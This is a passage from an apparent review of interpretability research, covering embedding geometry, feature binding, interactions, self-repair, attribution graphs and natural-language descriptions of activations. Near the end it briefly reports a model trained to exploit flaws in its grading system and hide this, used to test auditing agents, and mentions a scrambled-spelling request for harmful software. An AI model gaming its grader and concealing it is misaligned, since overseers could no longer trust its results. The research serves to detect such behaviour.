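More recent work provides an answer by finding the matches from the geometry itself. Researchers first did this by aligning word vectors from different languages without a dictionary. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to text embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole passage. Its method translates one model's vectors into another's without needing any passage that both models have encoded. The translations came close to the second model's own vectors,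 even when the models had different designs and training data. The translated vectors also retained enough information about the original documents to classify them.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) does the same between models for different kinds of input, again without matched examples or shared labels. Both papers draw on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models' geometries converge as the models and their training data grow.

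These results weaken the charge of circularity, because if the overall pattern is distinctive enough, we can work out which items correspond without first knowing what any of them mean. The results also favour comparing models holistically, since two SAEs trained on the same model can share fewer than half their latents. Models can therefore match in their overall pattern even when researchers cannot match their latents one by one.

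### Whether matching geometry means matching meaning

A pattern of distances does not always determine which item is which. If two networks each space the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, we could match Monday in one with Tuesday in the other, Tuesday with Wednesday, and so on, and every distance would still agree. We could also reverse the order of the days. Of the 14 ways to match the circles without changing any distance, only one pairs each day with itself.

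A holist can use more relations to match each position to the right day. Saturday and Sunday, for example, are probably closer to "weekend" than the other days are. Relations can identify every item only if the pattern they form has no symmetries, so holism works better for a large and varied network than for a small part of one. An atomist can more quickly check which position becomes active when the text mentions Monday. This method uses the network's connection to its input as well as the relations among its representations.

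Two models might also have similar geometry just because they learned from texts with similar patterns of words. Gangloff found that simple statistics about the words in the same texts reflected the distances between mathematical concepts at least as well as his concept vectors did. When he removed what the statistics could explain, the vectors no longer reflected those distances. Someone who accepts the distributional hypothesis would count similar word patterns as part of sharing a meaning, but they are not enough for someone who thinks that "dog" has its meaning because it refers to dogs. Matches between models trained on different kinds of input, such as text and images, are better evidence that the geometry reflects something in the world, because word statistics alone cannot account for them.

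Models with the same geometry could also use it differently. Gangloff distinguishes a reading vector, which reflects whether a text is about a concept, from a writing vector, which most strongly makes the model produce the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. Comparing the activations that texts produce in two models could therefore show a close match without showing whether the models use them in the same way. If Smith is right that a feature's meaning is its use, we would also have to compare the effects of those activations.

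Matching geometry answers the objection that holists cannot explain how different networks could have similar meanings, because it defines similarity in a way researchers can measure. It does not establish that the relations between items give them their meanings, because atomists would also expect networks that represent the same things to arrange them similarly.

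## Whether features combine by addition or depend on relations

Even if we had a complete list of a network's features and knew what each one meant, we would still need to know how they combine. The standard formula for an activation adds the features together, so their order and grouping don't affect the result.

### The binding problem

Suppose a single activation represents a picture of a red square and a blue circle, and the network has one direction for each colour and each shape. The activation is

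red + square + blue + circle

For a picture of a blue square and a red circle, it is

blue + square + red + circle

These are the same vector, so no later layer could tell the two pictures apart. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) explains that information about which features are present doesn't include how they make up objects. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), which argues that researchers can recover interpretable features from superposition, lists this binding problem as a key challenge.

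Russell made a similar point against the monists when he argued that a pair of people contains the same difference in height whichever of them is taller. But he faced a version of the problem himself. In *The Principles of Mathematics*, he considered the proposition "A differs from B", whose constituents are A, difference and B. A list of these three items does not assert anything, and adding relations to connect them only makes the list longer, as in Bradley's regress. Russell wrote that once analysis has destroyed a proposition's unity, "no enumeration of constituents will restore" the proposition. He thought the unity came from the verb, because "differs" joins A to B while the noun "difference" only names another item. He admitted that he could not explain this distinction clearly.

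A list of active features therefore includes less than Russell's atomism does. It includes "red" and "square", but not a particular thing that is both, or that thing's relation to the circle.

One solution is a separate direction for each combination, such as "red square". This works for a few colours and shapes, but a text can pair any name with any country, and a model cannot have a direction for every pair.

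In 1990, Smolensky proposed a more systematic solution, multiplying vectors before adding them. Multiplying each number in a colour's vector by each number in a shape's vector gives a grid of numbers. Let red and square both be (1, 0), and let blue and circle both be (0, 1). A red square then puts a 1 in the top left corner of the grid and a blue circle puts a 1 in the bottom right, while a blue square and a red circle fill the other two corners. We can add such grids together and still see which colour goes with which shape. The disadvantage is size, since two vectors of 100 numbers produce a grid of 10,000.

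### How language models bind

A language model can instead represent the red square at one token and the blue circle at another, because it computes a separate activation for every token. But it still has to connect tokens when a text mentions a person in one place and a fact about that person in another.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed an early account of how models do this. They used short texts that placed one person, Alice, in the capital of France and another, Bob, in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. On their account, the model adds one extra vector to the activations for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand. The activation for the country in pair number k is then

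country + b(k)

where the binding vector b(k) depends on the pair but not on which country it contains. Names have a matching series of vectors. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose binding vector matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second binding vectors by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the activation for the first country and subtracted it from the activation for the second, which should swap the binding vectors without changing the countries. In a model with about 30 billion weights, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now matched each person with the other's country. Swapping the names' binding vectors had the same effect. Swapping both pairs restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only the match matters. Random vectors of the same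 length had almost no effect.

Binding vectors can also be partly reused across tasks. On a version of the task with three pairs, vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors and 33% for guessing. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

Binding vectors work by addition, but only because the sums stay at separate tokens. If we added together the activations for both colours and both shapes, the total would contain the same four features and the same binding vectors whichever colour went with which shape.

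Models need more than one mechanism to handle longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that models find the answer by its position in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with pairs of texts designed so that different mechanisms would produce different answers.

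For example, in the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the model while it processed the first. If this activation carries the position "second", the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first text. If it carries a pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

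All three mechanisms played a role. In a small Gemma model, position controlled the answers at the beginning and end of a list of 20, but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle, where the model relied more on names and pointers. It needs pointers because a token's activation cannot include information from later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation for "Tim" cannot contain "tea", so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name with "tea" attached.

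Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the Gemma model's answers by adding three terms, one for each mechanism, with weights that depended on the place in the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions scored about 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone and 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely. The mechanisms also boosted or suppressed one another when they pointed to nearby places in the list. Since a sum predicted the answers so well, these interactions seem to have mattered less than the separate contributions.

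### Two characters at one token

A model can also represent more than one character at a single token. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read each character's trait at later points in the text. At tokens describing one character, the probes could read both that character's trait and the previous character's. The two kinds of information lay along largely separate directions, so "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" were different features. A sum of such features can distinguish a brave Alice followed by a calm Bob from a calm Alice followed by a brave Bob.

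The model used the two kinds of information differently. Bogdan and Lindsey changed the activations at one character's tokens and looked at how the model's answers to various questions changed. Information about the previous character helped the model answer who came after Alice and whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But it had almost no effect on whether the model could say if anyone was tall, or name the tall character. For those questions, the model used the tokens that described the tall character. A probe can therefore find a correct pairing at a token even if the model does not use it there to answer a question.

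Some sentences make it hard to keep pairings at separate tokens. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," the word "food" belongs both with Alice preparing and with Bob consuming. Most models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested often gave wrong answers about such sentences, and Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were almost always right. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, handled the difficult sentences most reliably, so the difficulty is not a general limit on what neural networks can represent. Nobody has shown how these two models do it.

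### Whether binding vectors answer Bradley

If we treat a binding vector as one more feature, Bradley's regress seems to start again. Red and square now share a third feature, the vector, and we can ask why sharing it makes them belong together.

Sharing a binding vector matters only because a later part of the network compares the vectors and retrieves the match. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads do the comparing. A head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers from one token's activation by numbers from the other's, so it can give matching vectors a high score. Because the comparison is an operation the network performs, no further vector is needed to connect the first ones.

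Adding binding vectors to the list therefore raises the same problem again, while the comparison solves it, at least as a question about how a network represents facts. In Russell's terms, a binding vector is like the noun "difference", which we can put on a list, and the comparison is like the verb "differs". Bradley could still ask what connects the comparison with the vectors it compares, but he could ask this about any physical process, so it is not a special difficulty for features.

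Matching vectors are still not enough for every relation. If Mary and John share a binding vector, we can tell that they belong to the same fact, but not whether Mary loves John or John loves Mary. The model also needs something that distinguishes their roles, as Russell's argument from asymmetrical relations would lead us to expect. Feng and Steinhardt's main task did not test this, because people and countries cannot exchange roles in "Alice lives in France". The separate directions for current and previous characters do distinguish the roles in an asymmetrical relation, "comes before".

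### A measure of interaction

When an attention head multiplies parts of two activations, the effect of one can depend on the other. We can measure such dependence for any two units, A and B, that we can keep or remove. If f is an output, such as the score for an answer, their interaction is

I = f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

Suppose the output is c without either unit, A always adds a, and B always adds b. Then

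I = (c + a + b) − (c + a) − (c + b) + c = 0

The interaction is therefore zero when the effects of the two units simply add up. Three rules with outputs of 0 or 1 show what else can happen:

| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive "or" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Researchers usually start with the whole network and remove one unit at a time. If the output is the "and" of two active units, removing either one lowers it from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it. If the output is their exclusive "or", removing either one raises it from 0 to 1, so each seems to suppress it, yet removing both leaves it at 0.

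When either of two units is enough to keep the output at 1, removing only one has no effect. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both lowers the output to 0.

Some interactions depend on the scale we use. If each of two units doubles a score, the four outputs are 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the interaction is 1. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is 0. The interactions in the table are nonzero on any scale that keeps different outputs distinct, because each rule has only two possible outputs.

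### Self-repair

Language models contain backups like these. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might therefore cause a network to develop backups. The same experiments also support studying parts separately, because removing a layer usually affected only a few later ones.

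*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined single attention heads in several models, including Pythia-1B, which it tested on a million tokens of text. When the researchers removed heads in later layers, the rest of the model often made up for some, but not all, of the loss.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair in a well-studied part of GPT-2. In a text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". The model's score for the right name is normally 2.57 higher than its score for the wrong one. Removing the three heads reduced this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each head alone.

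Gong and colleagues proved that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit if we study each unit only in the intact network. Both can have the same activation, and removing either can have no effect. They therefore removed the three main heads, then looked for heads whose removal now mattered more. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best of the standard methods they applied to the intact model.

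The result depended on which heads were removed first. When removing a different set of three heads did similar damage, the score was only about 0.40. So the backups seem to respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

We may be able to explain how GPT-2 normally chooses "Mary" while ignoring most of what the backup heads do, but we need to account for them to predict what happens when we remove the main heads. Self-repair also makes removal tests harder to interpret, since a unit may seem unnecessary only because the network can replace it.

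### How much latents interact

Attention heads are large components, so their interactions do not show that latents, the smaller units found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), interact too. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether latents do in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they removed various combinations of the 16 most active latents, leaving everything else in the activation unchanged. They fitted a sum of individual latent effects to the model's outputs for 256 combinations and used it to predict the outputs for another 128.

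They measured the share of the output's variance that the sum left unexplained. If we keep or remove each unit at random with equal probability, the best sum for the rules in the table leaves a third of the variance unexplained for "and" and for backups, and all of it for exclusive "or".

Language models were much closer to addition than this. Ma and colleagues tested three models on six tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. At the later layers they mainly studied, the typical unexplained share was between 1.5% and 8%. At early layers, it was roughly 11% to 32% for the tasks they measured there, partly because an early change passes through more of the network before it reaches the output.

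The researchers also divided up the same activations differently, by rotating the latents' 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same total. The effects of the original latents were closer to additive in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, addition left 2% of the variance unexplained with the original latents and 12% with the rotated ones. This is good evidence for the atomist, because it suggests that SAEs find units whose effects are unusually easy to separate.

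However, the changes may combine almost additively only when they are small. Halving their size reduced the unexplained share in eight of nine cases. Many systems would behave this way, since a curve looks almost straight over a short enough distance. The experiment also included only latents that were already active, so it would miss inactive backups.

Addition worked much less well for steering. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 chosen directions to Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,400 test questions. Summing the directions' individual effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Including an interaction term for each of the 120 pairs reduced this to 39%. Much of the remainder may depend on combinations of three or more directions, or on effects too small to estimate. We therefore cannot assume that directions will have the same effects in combination as they do separately.

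Interactions between features can also carry meaning. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE that rebuilds activations from products of latents as well as from single latents. The product of its latents for "coffee" and "star" corresponded to text about Starbucks. An atomist could instead give Starbucks its own latent, but this would hide the representation's parts and require another latent for every useful combination.

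### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs to trace how one feature leads to another, which we cannot learn from the size of an interaction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but predicts the outputs of the network's layers of neurons from their inputs, rather than rebuilding an activation. This let them replace those layers with the transcoder's latents and trace how the latents affected one another. The version for Claude had 30 million latents.

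Lindsey and colleagues' first example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while latents for "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. Both routes led to latents that favour saying "Austin". A shortcut also led there without depending on the intermediate step.

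Each link has a strength equal to the activation of the first latent multiplied by a weight. The total input to a latent is the sum of its incoming links:

input = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each a is the activation of an earlier latent or other source, and each w is the weight of its link. The latent becomes active only if its input passes a threshold. Suppose the Texas latents contribute 3 to a latent for "say Austin", the capital latents contribute 2, and the threshold is 4. Neither contribution is enough alone, but together they are. The links add up, yet the threshold produces an interaction of the "and" kind.

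The researchers checked the graph by changing latents in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for saying a capital led it to give answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results support the claim that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, and that this step can be changed separately from the request for a capital.

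To make the links combine by addition, Ameisen and colleagues fixed the attention pattern and the scaling that keeps activations at a suitable size, both at their values for the particular prompt. The attention pattern determines how much information each token receives from each earlier token. Because it is fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it.

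This omission matters most when the computation depends mainly on attention, as it does in binding. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. They suggested that the model might use binding vectors to connect "B" with "1945", in which case the graph left out the relation that explained the answer.

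The graphs also contain error terms, which correct for the difference between the transcoder's output and the model's own. Without these corrections, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model matched the model's next-token prediction on only half of the test prompts. Researchers cannot interpret an error term or trace where it came from. In one representative graph for the small model, latents and input tokens supplied 80% of the important inputs, but only 61% of the influence from input to output followed paths without error terms. In the graph for a request for harmful software disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly everything at the scrambled words was error.

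A standard graph includes only active latents, so it also leaves out dormant backups and latents that are inactive because something suppresses them. For example, Claude has latents that make it more likely to say it cannot answer. Latents for familiar names suppress these "cannot answer" latents, whose inactivity helps explain why Claude gives an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples from the successful cases, and said that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic later released a version of the method for models with public weights, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), so other researchers can test it on their own prompts. They will still have to make some choices by hand. For example, Lindsey and colleagues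 made "Texas" in the Dallas graph by grouping latents that had related meanings and played similar roles.

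## When a network can be explained part by part

Researchers found no satisfying explanation for most of the prompts they tried with attribution graphs. Better tools might explain the rest, or a model's behaviour might depend on the whole network in a way that no set of parts can capture. To tell these possibilities apart, we need an exact definition of explanatory holism, the view that we cannot work out how a system behaves by studying its parts separately.

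### What explanatory holism denies

Holism would be trivial if it meant only that parts interact. A key cannot open a door without a lock, but a locksmith can measure each on a separate bench and predict whether the key will turn. We can explain a system part by part if:

- we can find out what each part does while the other parts are missing or fixed at ordinary values;
- these findings, together with a diagram of the connections, let us predict what the whole system does; and
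- a person can follow the prediction.

Explanatory holism about a particular behaviour of a system is the claim that no division of the system into parts meets all these conditions. For neural networks, the requirement that a person can follow the prediction is essential. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a simple rule, so anyone with the weights can calculate the output, but billions of multiplications don't explain why a model answers "Austin".

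An interaction between two features does not by itself establish holism. If a latent activates only when two others together push it past a threshold, we can still predict the result by measuring each contribution and the threshold separately. Self-repair is better evidence, because when other attention heads are removed, a backup head does something it does not do in the intact network.

Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, described a middle case in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A system is nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak. Over a short time, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over a longer time, the other parts affect it, but only through an overall quantity such as their average.

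Simon's example was heat in a building. Suppose one room contains cubicles a and b, at 30 and 10 degrees, and the next room contains c and d, at 12 and 8. Each hour, the temperature of a changes to

a + 0.4(b − a) + k(c − a) + k(d − a)

where k measures how easily heat passes between the rooms. The other cubicles follow the same rule. Someone who studied the first room alone would leave out the terms with k. The table compares that person's predictions for cubicle a with what happens when the wall between the rooms is thick (k = 0.01) or thin (k = 0.2).

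| Time | Predicted from the first room alone | Thick wall | Thin wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22.0 | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| 3 hours | 20.1 | 19.5 | 15.0 |
| 48 hours | 20.0 | 15.7 | 15.0 |

With the thick wall, the prediction is off by 0.6 degrees after three hours. After two days it is off by 4.3 degrees, but we can correct it using only the average temperature of the other room. With the thin wall, it is off by 8 degrees within an hour, so the rooms are no longer useful parts. The building is still not holistic, because we can predict everything from the four cubicles and the rule. A failed division may only mean that we chose the wrong parts.

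In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson drew on Simon to study how scientists look for mechanisms. Scientists usually begin by dividing what a system does into simpler operations, then try to assign each one to a component. This works when a component's behaviour depends mainly on its own make-up rather than on the organisation of the whole. When it fails, the failure can help scientists discover that organisation. Bechtel and Richardson discussed neural networks as a case in which there may be no component that performs a recognisable step of the task.

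Near-decomposability is a matter of degree and can vary with the experiment. For example, Ma and colleagues found that individual effects nearly added up when they removed latents, but not when they added steering directions.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known success of the part-by-part approach is the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The researchers showed that the latent responded to the bridge and that it reached its highest activations only for this bridge, though similar things activated it weakly. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the second check was needed because a latent for bridges or famous landmarks would also respond to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified the latent, the model named the bridge even when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

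Here researchers studied one latent by itself and correctly predicted how changing it would affect the whole model. But they predicted only the topic of the model's answers. Amplifying a latent also does not show how the model uses it at ordinary strength.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers have had more detailed success with networks trained to have separable parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron could exchange information with only a few others.

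The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well, fixing every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. These circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a quoted string with the same kind of mark that opened it. The whole circuit had 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. In general, the circuits were enough to perform their tasks, and removing them from the intact network severely damaged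 its performance.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the model writes two if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, because the length would dilute the average. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This meets the conditions for a part-by-part explanation better than the bridge example does, because the researchers derived a surprising failure of the whole model from what they knew about a few of its parts.

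But these networks are easy to take apart because they were trained to be. Gao and colleagues say that such models are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day. They also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer, but call those results preliminary.

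A circuit explains what a part does in one task, but the same part may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights on a broad sample of text. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. Then, on text the language model had not seen when writing the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked whether this undid most of the effect of removing it.

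By the strictest measure used, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model. Sparse training makes a large difference, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse model still have no short explanation of this kind. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

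Single weights may be poor parts of an ordinary network even if the network has good ones. Another approach keeps the trained network as it is and writes its weights as a sum of components. For example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix,

(3, 1; 1, 3) = (2, 2; 2, 2) + (1, −1; −1, 1)

The input (1, 1) gives the output (4, 4), which comes entirely from the first component. The input (1, −1) gives (2, −2), which comes entirely from the second. The two operations are separate even though every weight in the original matrix contributes to both.

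In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method for finding such components. The components must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary for any one input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several very small networks. The components are operations rather than represented properties, so they come closer than a list of features to explaining how a network computes. But the same weights can be split in many ways, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ask whether the components reflect the network or the objective that produced them, a doubt that also applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

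### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs find a network's real parts, their latents should be useful for detecting concepts. Several teams tested this in 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and that Google DeepMind gave its SAE work lower priority after disappointing results.

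Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 sets of labelled text. They included conditions that might favour SAEs, such as few examples or wrong labels. SAEs won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts either. One of the best methods subtracted the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it.

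These results count against SAEs as a way of finding a network's parts, but they are weak evidence for holism. The simple methods that beat SAEs also read a concept from one direction, and they learn it from labelled examples, while an SAE has to learn its features without labels for the concepts it will be tested on. A defender of separable parts can therefore argue that the directions exist and that SAEs often miss them. But a direction that predicts a concept well may not be one that the network uses, so the success of simple methods does not establish that the network has separable parts.

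### Knowledge with no item of its own

Holists have a stronger argument if a network can act on information without representing it in any one place. In *Styles of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representation, in which some item in a system stands for the information, from tacit representation, in which the system is built to act on the information. A pocket calculator can add 2 and 2 correctly without containing any statement of the rules of arithmetic.

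Some representation must be tacit. If a chess player needed an explicit rule for moving a knight, the player would also need a way to apply that rule. If applying each rule required another explicit rule, the player would need infinitely many rules.

Smith applied the idea to AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result. We can find the decision in the program, and perhaps the network's estimates for particular positions, but there may be no part of the program, such as a "this move is stronger because" feature, that represents the reason for the decision.

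This is a good argument against the claim that a list of features describes everything a model does, but it doesn't support explanatory holism, because AlphaZero's choice has a clear explanation in terms of parts. The network estimates the value of positions, and the search compares them. Engineers can study each part separately and predict how the two will work together. The explanation is a procedure rather than a property the network represents, so we would have to look for it in the network's operations.

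William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a more radical argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and nobody could identify a part that stored the extra proposition. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that in such a network it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a particular answer. They argued that if human memory works the same way, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them do not exist.

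Defenders replied that each proposition produces its own pattern of activation in the hidden units, and that propositions with related contents often produce similar patterns. Ramsey and his co-authors answered that a pattern present only while the network processes a proposition cannot be where the network stores that proposition the rest of the time.

Weight decomposition suggests a better reply. In the matrix example, every weight serves both operations, but we can still separate the two operations. So a network that spreads each proposition over all its weights may still have a separate part for each one. The difference between the two networks doesn't rule this out either, since training can reach different weights that do the same job. We can test whether a network stores a fact separately by looking for a change to the weights that removes that fact and leaves the others alone. The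 1990 network had only four hidden units for 16 propositions, so it had little room to store them separately.

### The complex-systems objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against trying to explain AI models from the bottom up. They compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing individual molecules. In complex systems, they argue, many weak connections between components produce behaviour that a few of the same components would not show. They add that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation of the components matters more than any one of them.

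They also argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so nobody should expect an explanation of its behaviour to fit into a paragraph. A shorter description would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. And they think attempts to explain models this way have had poor results. In 2023, for example, DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-weight model used for one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

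Defenders can accept the comparison with the weather. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but they still divide the atmosphere into regions and track the pressure and temperature of each. Simon's account explains why this works, since regions mostly affect one another through these overall quantities. The objection therefore rules out only parts that are too small. Robustness to missing layers does not clearly favour holism either, because it might mean that other layers compensate, or that the missing layer had little effect on the rest, as in a nearly decomposable system.

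The objection about size is harder to answer. The string-closing circuit shows that one behaviour of a large system can have a short explanation, so researchers don't need to summarise the whole model in a paragraph. But that circuit covers a narrow task, and an explanation of common cases may not hold for rare ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them to control a model. In practice these patterns are often directions in activation space, so their alternative still relies on the weak form of the feature assumption. But they give up trying to build a complete explanation out of small parts.

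In *Scalable end-to-end interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt thinks that a full bottom-up explanation may be impossible, but he agrees with its supporters that networks build complex things from simpler ones. He proposes training AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, while requiring the information to pass through a form that people can read. He values sparse features because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the network's own units.

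### Describing a whole activation in words

Several recent methods follow this approach and translate activations into ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer questions about another model's activations. They insert the activations into the fine-tuned model's prompt in place of some words and add a question, such as whether the text that produced them is positive. The researchers know the answers to the training questions, for instance because they can see that text.

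One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks.

An oracle's answer may also be fabricated, or too vague to be wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced both problems by using better training examples and activations from several layers, but their oracles still often hallucinated. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 47% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers that came up at least eight times, 94% were right, but only 19% of cases met that standard.

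Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for questions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, as in an SAE, but an NLA uses English text instead of a list of latents. The reconstructions captured between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

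The descriptions have helped researchers find things they were not looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions indicated that it represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which translated questions had untranslated answers. In a separate test, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved strangely. Researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in its grading system and to hide this. With NLA descriptions, agents could discover the cause without seeing the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help them.

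One worry is that the describer merely guesses the surrounding text and comments on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models with the same starting point but different secret words. The same text produced different descriptions for different models, so the descriptions must have used the activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that a small model usually guessed facts such as a writer's native language better from NLA descriptions than from the writer's own text.

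### What a good reconstruction proves

The descriptions contain information from the activations, but also many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about details. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual claims.

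Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced individual claims in a publicly available NLA's descriptions with false ones. The reconstructions were good overall, but only about 2% of the specific claims detectably affected them. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be present.

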